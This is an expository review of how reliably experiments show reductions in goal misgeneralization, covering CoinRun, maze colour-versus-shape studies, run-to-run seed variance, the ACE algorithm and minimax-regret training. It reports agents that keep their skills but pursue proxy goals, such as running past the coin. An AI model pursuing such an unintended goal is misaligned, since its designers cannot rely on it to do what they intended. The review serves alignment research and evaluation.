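# Statistical reliability of reported reductions in goal misgeneralization

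## Goal misgeneralization and what a claim to have reduced it asserts

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what the designers want. The failure can occur even when the reward is correct, because pursuing some other goal, the proxy goal, would have earned nearly the same reward in training as pursuing the intended one. An agent that has learned the proxy goal appears to behave as intended until the two goals call for different behavior.

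Competence makes goal misgeneralization worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skillfully, collected repeated penalties, and scored far below an agent moving at random.

Several groups have since reported interventions (changes to the training data, objective, prompt or algorithm) that make goal misgeneralization less common. How far to believe such a report depends on what the claim means as well as on the quality of the evidence. "The intervention reduced goal misgeneralization" can mean at least three things, and an experiment can establish one of them without establishing the others.

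### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. An attempt ends when the agent touches the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps, according to *CoinRun* (2023).

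During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies as well as before. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something close to moving right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this example to explain the problem.

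An agent that runs right may have learned to move right or to reach the end wall, so identifying its proxy goal takes further work. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right.

Another complication is that an agent that runs right will sometimes collect the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, even when the coin had never moved during training, so they may not have been wholly indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible in the game itself. Their agents' average reward hardly changed, which suggests that they had collected nearly all their coins by accident.

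### Lost skill and the wrong goal

A low score in a new situation can also mean that the agent has lost the ability to play. In conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees images with altered contrast. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Neither case is goal misgeneralization, but you could not tell that from the score alone.

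Experimenters therefore need to measure both the agent's skill and its goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted skill failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal failures, in which it missed the coin but reached the end. They counted skill failures on training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and goal failures on levels where the coin had been moved. Using different levels for the two counts is probably harmless in CoinRun, where moving the coin changes little else, but it would not be harmless in an environment where the shift also makes the task harder.

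Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' skill and goals on the same levels. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They measured skill by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Their measure of the goal was how often the agent reached one object before the other. Because an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

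Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal definition. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did in an episode, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the behavior came from something pursuing a goal. Its probability is a weighted sum over possible reward functions R:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the weight given to each reward function in advance. The other explanation is that the behavior came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions, and P(τ | device) is the same kind of sum over possible rules. A policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average. In a small grid world, the calculation worked as intended, giving a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was an agent, and about 0.07 for one that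 had memorized a route and moved at random once off it.

The definition is not fully precise. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation becomes intractable in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that it could do so after a little further tuning. The maze and CoinRun experiments instead use a behavioral count and a cut-off that the experimenter picks.

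### Why the test levels matter

Such a count is informative only on levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable return on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right is non-distinguishing, since running right serves both goals.

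Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain how the wrong goal can survive training. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere has an average return at most α below the optimum, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, the loss is at most 0.001, and ordinary training often stops further from the optimum than that. They prove that such an agent can therefore count as a successful product of training, but not that training will produce it, which depends on what the network learns easily.

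The same reasoning applies to testing. A coin-seeker and a right-runner would both score highly on a thousand test levels with the coin at the end, so an intervention that changed one into the other would appear to have no effect. Even on a level that can distinguish the two goals, the coin may lie on a right-runner's path, so the invisible-coin baseline is worth computing.

### Training runs, levels, episodes and seeds

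The agent in these experiments is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and returns a probability for each possible action. Its weights start as random numbers. As the agent plays, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out well more likely, and training ends after a fixed amount of play. Langosco and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

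CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, a suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Software generates the levels, so the supply is almost unlimited. An episode is one attempt at a level. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on few levels overfit badly, and that agents sometimes needed 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as old ones. Experimenters therefore normally stop training, let the agent play many levels it has never seen, and record what it does.

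A training run involves several kinds of random choice, usually determined by a single number called the random seed. The seed sets the initial weights, which levels the agent meets and in what order, and which actions it tries while exploring. (Procgen builds each level from a number that is also called a seed, but that number identifies a layout and doesn't affect the agent's initial weights.) *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the initial weights to nature and the stream of experience to nurture. The two interact because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, so an early chance event changes what the agent does next and therefore what it learns from.

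Two runs of the same training procedure can produce agents with different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found agents that differed only in their random seed and navigated equally well but preferred different objects. Run-to-run variance is the spread in behavior among such agents.

An agent also may not pursue one goal consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek colored shapes in mazes, offered them pairs of objects, and recorded how often each agent reached each object first over 100 episodes per pair. Because these results are rates, anyone who wants to report the misgeneralizing share, the proportion of training runs whose agent pursues the proxy goal, has to decide how high a rate counts as pursuing it.

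### Three things a reported reduction can mean

Patterson and colleagues distinguish a single agent from the algorithm, the process that produces agents, much as a biologist distinguishes one rat from its subspecies. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for language models, between a particular trained model and the procedure that produced it. A claim that an intervention reduced goal misgeneralization can be about a particular model or about the training procedure, and there is more than one kind of claim about the procedure.

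A claim to have reduced goal misgeneralization may mean that one particular network, trained with the intervention, pursues the proxy goal less often than another particular network trained without it. Testing both networks for many episodes on levels where the proxy and intended goals lead to different behavior is enough to establish this.

A claim to have reduced goal misgeneralization may be about the training procedure on average, meaning that if one could train unlimited agents each way, the mean rate of proxy-seeking would be lower with the intervention. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) formalizes this by treating an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each run as one draw from it.

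The claim may instead mean that someone who applies the intervention once, with a new random seed, is less likely to get an agent that pursues the proxy goal.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A group trains agents on CoinRun with the standard method, with intervention A, and with intervention B, doing five runs of each. It tests every agent on 1,000 distinguishing levels, designed so that no agent can touch the coin by accident, and records the percentage of levels in which the agent runs past the coin to the end.

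| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Runs above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Intervention A | 5 | 60 | 10 | 45 | 25 | 29 | 1 of 5 |
| Intervention B | 1 | 2 | 85 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 1 of 5 |

If the group had stopped after Run 1, it would have seen the rate fall from 30% for the standard agent to 5% for the agent from intervention A. Testing on another thousand levels would probably move either figure by no more than about three points, so the claim that the second agent has the lower rate is well supported, and the remaining runs do not change it. But across all five runs, the mean rates are 30% for the standard agents and 29% for the agents from intervention A, which is no evidence that the intervention lowers the rate on average. Intervention A also produced the only agent of the ten that ran past the coin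 more than half the time. Five runs cannot show that A raises the rate, but they give no reason to expect an improvement from the next run.

Hundreds more runs of intervention B might confirm the pattern, with four agents in five almost always taking the coin and one in five running past it 85% of the time. The claim that B lowers the average rate would then be true, since 18% is well below 30%. But the chance that the next run produces an agent that mostly pursues the proxy goal would have risen from near zero to one in five. The claims about the average and the next run are equivalent only if each agent misgeneralizes either always or never, because the average rate then equals the share of agents that misgeneralize.

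Real results can look like B. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study of language models, only one of the tested training corpora kept every seed near the floor. Each of the others had at least one seed in which the unwanted behavior spread to situations where it was not supposed to occur. The main plot averages over seeds, so it doesn't show how much the runs differ.

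The usual statistical summary describes only the average. As Patterson and colleagues explain, a 95% confidence interval around a mean shrinks toward zero width as the number of runs grows, because it describes uncertainty about the mean. They compare it with the tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a chosen proportion of individual agents, such as 90%, which settles at the true spread as more agents are trained. An experimenter could therefore know B's mean to within a tenth of a point and still have a one in five chance of getting a bad agent.

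Which claim matters depends on the reader. A company about to release a particular model needs to know about that model, and can test it directly. A researcher choosing between training methods will mostly care about the average across runs, while anyone who can train only once should care about the next run. Published wording seldom makes clear which claim is meant. Shah and colleagues write that varying the coin's position more "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their preferred methods "more robust", and the full title of the 2023 CoinRun paper includes *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Readers have to infer the claim from the experimental design. The CoinRun result of Shah and colleagues averages over 10 seeds with 1,000 episodes each, so it is evidence about the training procedure, but readers can use it to judge the next run only if the ten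 separate results are also reported.

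## Experiments that retrain the same agent hundreds of times

Researchers have to repeat the same training procedure many times and examine every resulting agent to estimate how likely the next run is to go wrong. Training is expensive, so most studies stop at a handful of runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, plotted averages over seeds with a band of one standard error, and their map of one maze agent's performance across cheese positions shows only the first of eight seeds.

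In a study presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. Within each batch, the agents differed only in their random seed. The study is the most direct measurement so far of how much goal misgeneralization varies between training runs.

### A maze that trains in 40 minutes

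The study began as an attempt to reproduce an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They had trained agents to reach a yellow line in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, then offered them the same choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents reliably chose the gem across several seeds. This was goal misgeneralization if the designers had wanted the agents to seek lines.

The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The red line also had a few yellow pixels on it. An agent cannot head for a line that is missing from its image, so they judged the original result to be relatively weak evidence of a preference for the gem.

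They redrew the objects in pure colors, fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed the dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Touching either object now ended the episode. These changes also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. A hundred runs on one processor would take less than three days, compared with five and a half months in the original maze.

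Each batch normally had 100 agents. Because the seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, the study cannot separate their effects. Every agent then played the same 1,000 unseen levels, so none had an easier test. Scores differed between agents by far more than the sampling error of about three points.

The 80% cut-off for a full preference allows for accidental contact with the other object. It is a rough guide because it came from testing a single agent. A rate of 20% likewise counts as a full preference for the other object. Some agents in a later batch went above 80%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that these agents were steering around the other object, perhaps treating it as a wall.

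### One batch of agents, three colors of line

Most of the first 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several kept their skill but had no preference. The seed seems to matter only a little on this test.

When the same 100 agents had to choose between the yellow gem and a green line, many now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent. With a blue line, the agents went for the gem, but some lost their skill. How much the agents seemed to vary therefore depended on the test. An experimenter who had tried only the red line would have concluded that retraining produces nearly the same agent every time.

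Small samples can hide such a split. If a procedure produces line-seekers and gem-seekers equally often, three runs will all produce the same type one time in four.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the split to the way the agent receives color. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a network can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. Either method earns the same reward in training.

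Suppose an agent has learned to use the green channel of its input. In that channel, a green line looks exactly like the line it trained on, so the agent goes to the line. An agent that uses the red channel can't detect the green line but can detect the yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. Both may be heading for whatever shows up in the channel they happened to learn, although to an observer the first seems to follow shape and the second color.

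On this account, a red line should split the agents as a green one does, with the roles reversed, but in the first batch it did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to the textured backgrounds, whose colors are not evenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the red-line and green-line results were much more alike. In another batch, with grey backgrounds, the difference disappeared, although more of those agents lost skill.

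In a further test, the black-background agents chose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. If the channel explains the goal, agents that favor the green line should also favor the yellow gem over the red line, and they tended to. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second.

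The relationship is fairly strong, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger one. One agent, named Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent relying only on the green channel should have ignored the red line, so Agent-8894 had probably also learned something about shape.

The explanation also failed a cleaner test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel carries any signal, and expected no goal misgeneralization. When the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, even though the two objects are equally bright in the red channel and only the line has the right shape. The researchers say they cannot explain this, but the seed must affect more than the choice of channel.

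One could argue that these agents differ in how they recognize objects and that none of them has learned a different goal. Their behavior still counts as goal misgeneralization by the usual experimental standard, but the distinction matters to anyone testing an intervention. Changing the background textures altered how many agents went for the gem, so an intervention could lower the rate in one maze merely by making a different channel easier to learn. There would then be little reason to expect the same benefit elsewhere.

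### Behaviors that appeared once in 512 runs

The largest batch had 512 agents, each trained to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and skill for each pair. They then looked for unusual agents by sorting the results and running clustering and outlier-detection programs.

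Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines used a single color channel. Agent-2505 had no color preference and stayed skilled in every test. Although they had trained on a white line, two other agents did not prefer it to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

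A search through more than 11,000 numbers, 22 for each of 512 agents, will always turn up some apparent patterns by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one that they found. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all the rates were between 45% and 50%, so this cycle of preferences was almost certainly noise.

Agent-439, by contrast, showed a strong preference over 1,000 levels, which cannot be an accident of testing. It is much less certain how often the training procedure would produce another agent like it, since one case in 512 runs is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. If the true rate were one in 512, a study with ten runs would have about a 2% chance of including such an agent.

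The paper presents its results as scatter plots with one dot per agent, and describes proportions in words such as "most" and "many". To calculate the share of agents that misgeneralize, a reader would have to choose a cut-off and count the dots. However, the plots show every run, which an average with an error bar would not.

### One run each of 298 procedures

In their May 2026 study, Brown and Young trained one agent with each of many procedures, which they call training pipelines, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated one procedure many times. A pipeline has one or two stages, and in each stage the agent learns to reach a particular colored shape in an 8-by-8 maze.

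The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 objects, which combined three colors with four shapes. They then made copies of each agent and continued training them on a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. That gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12. Another 190 pipelines included a distractor, an object that earned no reward, which brought the total to 298 agents.

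Brown and Young tested each agent on 24 objects, some with a color or shape that no agent had trained on. The objects form 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair, for a total of 27,600.

They summarized an agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent reaches A before B is

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

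If an agent's choices are orderly, scores fitted to some of the pairs should predict the others. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent reached more often in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties in which the two rates were less than ten points apart.

This is good evidence that agents have consistent preferences even among objects they never trained on. But the calculation compares each agent only with itself, so it doesn't show whether a second run would produce the same preferences, and Agent-439 might have passed as easily as any other agent.

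Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its pipeline alone. The model tracks ten numbers, one for each color or shape, and simulates how training would change them. It has 57 adjustable parameters, which all 298 agents share. They measured its error as the average divergence between predicted and observed choice rates. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome was equally likely and 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's own behavior.

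Knowing the pipeline therefore closed nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and fitting each agent separately. The model did almost as well on pipelines it had not been fitted to, with an error of 0.153. So what an agent pursues depends heavily on its training history. Shapes generally mattered more than colors, and preferences learned in the first stage often persisted through the second.

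The remaining fifth of the gap could come from the model being too simple or from random variation between seeds. Separating the two would require several runs of the same pipeline, but each of the 298 agents came from a different pipeline.

Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one seed per agent, and argue that the many combinations of objects play a similar role to multiple seeds. This is largely right for averages. If many agents trained on crosses tend to seek crosses, one odd run will not overturn the finding. But the agents are not fully independent. Each of the 12 original agents was the starting point for eight of the two-stage ones, so a chance quirk in the first stage could carry over into all eight. Some of the appendix's examples also compare only two or three individual agents, so a new seed might change those results.

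The symmetries could also provide a rough check on how much the random seed affects the results. Red and blue each occupy one color channel, and Brown and Young treat them as interchangeable in training. Training one agent on a red ring and another on a blue ring therefore amounts to running the same procedure twice with the colors swapped, and any difference beyond the swap would be due to chance. Readers could make this comparison from the appendix, which plots each agent's preferences, although the single-stage agents without distractors provide only four such pairs.

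The two studies do not contradict each other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mostly trained agents on yellow or white objects, which can be found through more than one channel, whereas Brown and Young's colored objects used one channel each. The seed may therefore have had less influence on Brown and Young's results, although the puzzling batch trained on red lines is a reason to doubt this explanation.

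### Using either design to judge an intervention

Neither study tested an intervention against goal misgeneralization, but an experimenter could adapt both designs to do so.

An experimenter could train, say, 100 agents with the intervention and 100 without, and compare the two distributions of results. That would give an estimate of the share of agents that misgeneralize in each group, and would show whether the intervention helps most agents a little or a few agents a lot. The closest comparison in the 2023 study is the change from textured to black backgrounds, with 100 agents for each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the backgrounds in the test levels too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. This design also gives little evidence about other tasks, since an intervention that works for 100 agents looking for a yellow line may do nothing for agents looking for a blue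 ring.

An experimenter could instead train each of 100 pipelines once with the intervention and once without. If the proxy goal became less common on average, that would be decent evidence of a general benefit, and it would cover a far wider range of goals than retraining one agent does. But for any single pipeline, the difference between the two agents might be due to the seed.

Rare failures are even harder to attribute. Suppose two of the 100 agents trained with the intervention pursue the proxy goal. Two of the pipelines might always produce such an agent, and the designers could then avoid them. Or every pipeline might produce one about once in 50 runs, and avoiding those two would not help. Rerunning those two pipelines a few times with new seeds would usually distinguish these cases. In Brown and Young's study, a second run of only the 12 single-stage pipelines would have given a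 first estimate of how much the seed matters.

A more recent experiment combines the two designs on a small scale. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They varied how often the cheese was in the corner and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards, and ran 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 combinations. They cite the 2023 study but use a different environment and training algorithm, so their experiment extends the earlier approach rather than replicating the study.

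The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate each agent's performance exactly. With no sampling error from test episodes, all the variation they found among agents with the same settings came from training.

Agents typically went through three stages. They first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese only if it was on the way. Finally they learned to go straight to the cheese. With one combination of settings, some runs but not others skipped the corner-seeking stage. The timing of the transitions between stages also varied from seed to seed.

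The proportion of agents that pursue the corner depends on when training stops. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping one of their example runs earlier would have produced an agent that went for the corner. An intervention that only speeds up learning would therefore appear to reduce goal misgeneralization at one stopping point and have no effect at a later one. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to test the agents from every seed at several points in training.

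### Larger models

All of these agents are small networks in very simple mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their environment may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalization, and they expect more complex agents that work from images to show real preferences between color and shape. The proportions they found are therefore not reliable estimates for other systems. A 5-by-5 maze with two objects could exaggerate the influence of the seed because many solutions fit the task equally well, or understate it because there are few goals an agent could learn.

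Ramanauskas and Şimşek do expect the basic problem to persist. Sellam and colleagues found that language models trained from different seeds can behave differently, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think even the largest models may have rare behaviors that depend on the seed. Repeating their experiment on such models would be infeasible. They therefore advise caution about any explanation of a model's behavior, because an explanation that is true of one model may be false of another trained in the same way.

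Outside the maze experiments, *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. The measured effect for the accuracy objective was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs, and each was statistically significant against that run's own controls. Two teams that each trained once, with different seeds, could therefore have published opposite findings.

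## Published interventions on reinforcement learning agents and the runs behind them

Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train hundreds of agents because each took 40 minutes. An agent for the full CoinRun game takes about 30 hours, so training ten agents with an intervention and ten without would occupy one graphics processor for 25 days. The long training time probably explains much of why the groups that report reductions in goal misgeneralization have trained far fewer agents. Some of these groups do not report how many agents they trained.

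Most of the interventions follow from the account of how a proxy goal survives training. If too few training levels penalize the proxy goal, designers can add more by hand or build a training process that finds them. Other researchers leave training unchanged and intervene afterwards, for example by asking a person which goal the designers meant.

### Moving the coin during training

To test the most direct remedy, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the end of the level, and counted each agent's goal failures.

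Goal failures became far less common when 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and rarer still as that share rose.

Langosco and colleagues state that the behavior in their experiments was consistent across "multiple random seeds", but they do not give the number of seeds, the number of test episodes or an interval for the 2% result. They do report that a maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, and they give a 95% interval for an analysis of 950 game images. These samples are trials and images, not training runs, so they could not show how a second training run might have differed.

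The experiment provides strong evidence about the particular agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. It also provides some evidence about the average run, because they trained a separate agent for each share of randomly placed coins and the failure rate fell as that share rose. It provides little evidence about how often a newly trained agent would still run past the coin.

This was also their only experiment in which agents trained on levels like the test levels. It therefore showed that a small amount of evidence about the intended goal can be enough to teach it. It did not test whether agents would do well in a kind of level they had never seen.

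Shah and colleagues came closer to testing that. They moved the coin a short way in most levels, rather than a long way in a few. The coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost part of the level, and they widened that part from one training setting to the next. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level collected it wherever it appeared in testing, although most test positions lay outside that range.

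The plots show average rewards over 1,000 episodes but not how many training runs each average includes. These averages give some support for a claim about the average run, because each range of coin positions required separate training and even slight variation in position helped. They cannot show whether a few agents still ran to the right regardless of where the coin was.

The two CoinRun results are stronger together than either is alone. The groups used different training algorithms and varied the coin's position in different ways, and both found that modest variety was enough.

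Modest variety in the goal's position was not enough to prevent misgeneralization in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random in a region around the top-right corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test in which the cheese usually sat in the top-left corner and sometimes appeared in a region around it. Ordinary training did badly at every region size. The 2% and 20% figures therefore describe CoinRun, and a designer working in another environment would need to find the right amount of variety again.

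Shah and colleagues give another example in a small grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids monsters. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. When they tested it on 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, which left fewer steps for collecting apples.

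An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Over 100 test episodes, it behaved almost identically to an agent trained on the full 200 steps. This is mild evidence against large run-to-run variance, which would make such a close match between two separately trained agents unlikely. Shah and colleagues write that more diverse training "fixes the issue". That is a reasonable description of this agent, but one comparison is not quite enough to show that another agent trained the same way would also avoid the problem.

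The timing of the extra variety may matter too. When Brown and Young trained agents in two stages whose goals shared a color or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Langosco and colleagues mixed levels with moved coins into training from the outset, so 2% may not be enough for a designer who finds that a finished agent runs to the right and then trains it further on a few such levels.

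### Asking a person which reward was intended

The 2023 paper *CoinRun*, by Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI and colleagues, describes a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) that needs no reward information from the new levels.

The agent first trained as usual on levels with the coin at the end, and the algorithm used the record of which situations had brought a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. It mostly moved right and saved images of the first 50 time steps. The algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.

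Armstrong and colleagues then made two versions of the agent. The "prudent" version pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other version, a person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the one that showed the intended goal. This choice was the only human feedback. This version then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

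They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with random coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if the levels are independent, a success rate p measured on n levels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the best agent this is √(0.717 × 0.283 / 50,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±0.4 points. The gap between that agent and the standard one is 12.57 points, more than 40 times the standard error of the gap, so chance in the choice of test levels cannot explain it.

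Luck in training might explain some of the ACE agent's advantage over the standard agent. The ±0.4 points describe the uncertainty in how one trained agent performs on new levels, and a second agent trained the same way could differ by much more. Armstrong and colleagues do not state how many agents they trained. The design therefore supports the claim that this ACE agent gets the coin more often than this standard agent, but it does not show whether the same would hold on average across training runs or in the next run.

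They also describe the improvement as more than four-fold, a figure that deserves more caution than the percentages. It is the ratio of the two agents' margins over the simple program. The ACE agent's margin is 71.70 − 55.50 = 16.20 points and the standard agent's is 59.13 − 55.50 = 3.63 points, so the ratio is about 4.5. The ratio is unstable because the standard agent's margin is so close to zero. Sampling error over test levels alone would allow anything from about 3.9 to 5.3, and a change of training seed could matter more. If another standard agent had got the coin in 57.3% of levels, the improvement would have been nine-fold, and at 61% it would have been three-fold.

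The ratio is also hard to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent beats the simple program only because it is better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. If so, the standard agent may have almost no tendency to seek the coin, and dividing by its margin over the simple program is a poor measure of how much the agent's goal has changed.

The share of levels in which the agent missed the coin is a plainer measure. It was 40.87% for the standard agent and 28.30% for the ACE agent, a reduction of about 31%. The prudent agent's reduction was about 15%. These improvements are substantial, but "solving" in the paper's title overstates them, because the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

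The agent may have died in some of those remaining misses. Armstrong and colleagues report only how often each agent got the coin, so readers can't tell whether a miss came from lost skill or the wrong goal. The ACE agent also had 100,000 more steps of practice on the test levels than the standard agent did. That is a small addition to the 200 million steps of original training, but giving a standard agent the same extra practice, with a reward for reaching the end, would have shown whether the practice affected the result.

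There is good evidence that the ACE agent's goal changed. Armstrong and colleagues show a level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back and collects the coin. In another level, the standard agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. These are selected examples, but an agent that had only become better at running right would not turn back.

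The scores are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues because the two groups used different baselines. ACE is also proprietary, so an outside group cannot simply retrain the agent with new seeds.

### Training against an adversary

Moving the coin by hand works only if the designers already suspect that the agent will learn to run to the right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search automatically for levels that expose a wrong goal. Their approach assumes that the designers can generate such levels and reward the agent correctly in them, but nobody has to identify the levels in advance.

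The methods rely on regret, which is the gap between the best average return that any agent could get on a level and the return that this agent gets. For a policy π on a level θ,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese in ten steps, and the reward is multiplied by 0.999 for every step after the first. The best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. A mouse that goes to the top-left corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.99. If the cheese is in that corner, or if walls cut it off completely, the same mouse has zero regret because no mouse could do better.

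During training, a program called the adversary selects levels on which the agent's regret is high, while the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. The agent's objective, called minimax expected regret, is to minimize its regret on the worst mixture of levels the adversary could choose.

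Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about minimax regret. Theorem 1 shows that an agent pursuing the proxy goal can pass as successfully trained when distinguishing levels are rare. If a fraction β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, such an agent's return on the intended goal falls short of the best possible by more than β × C, where C is the minimum loss that defines a distinguishing level.

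Theorem 2 states that any policy within some tolerance ε of the best minimax regret will also come within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels deployment brings. The proof is short:

1. The deployment mixture is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its regret on the worst mixture.
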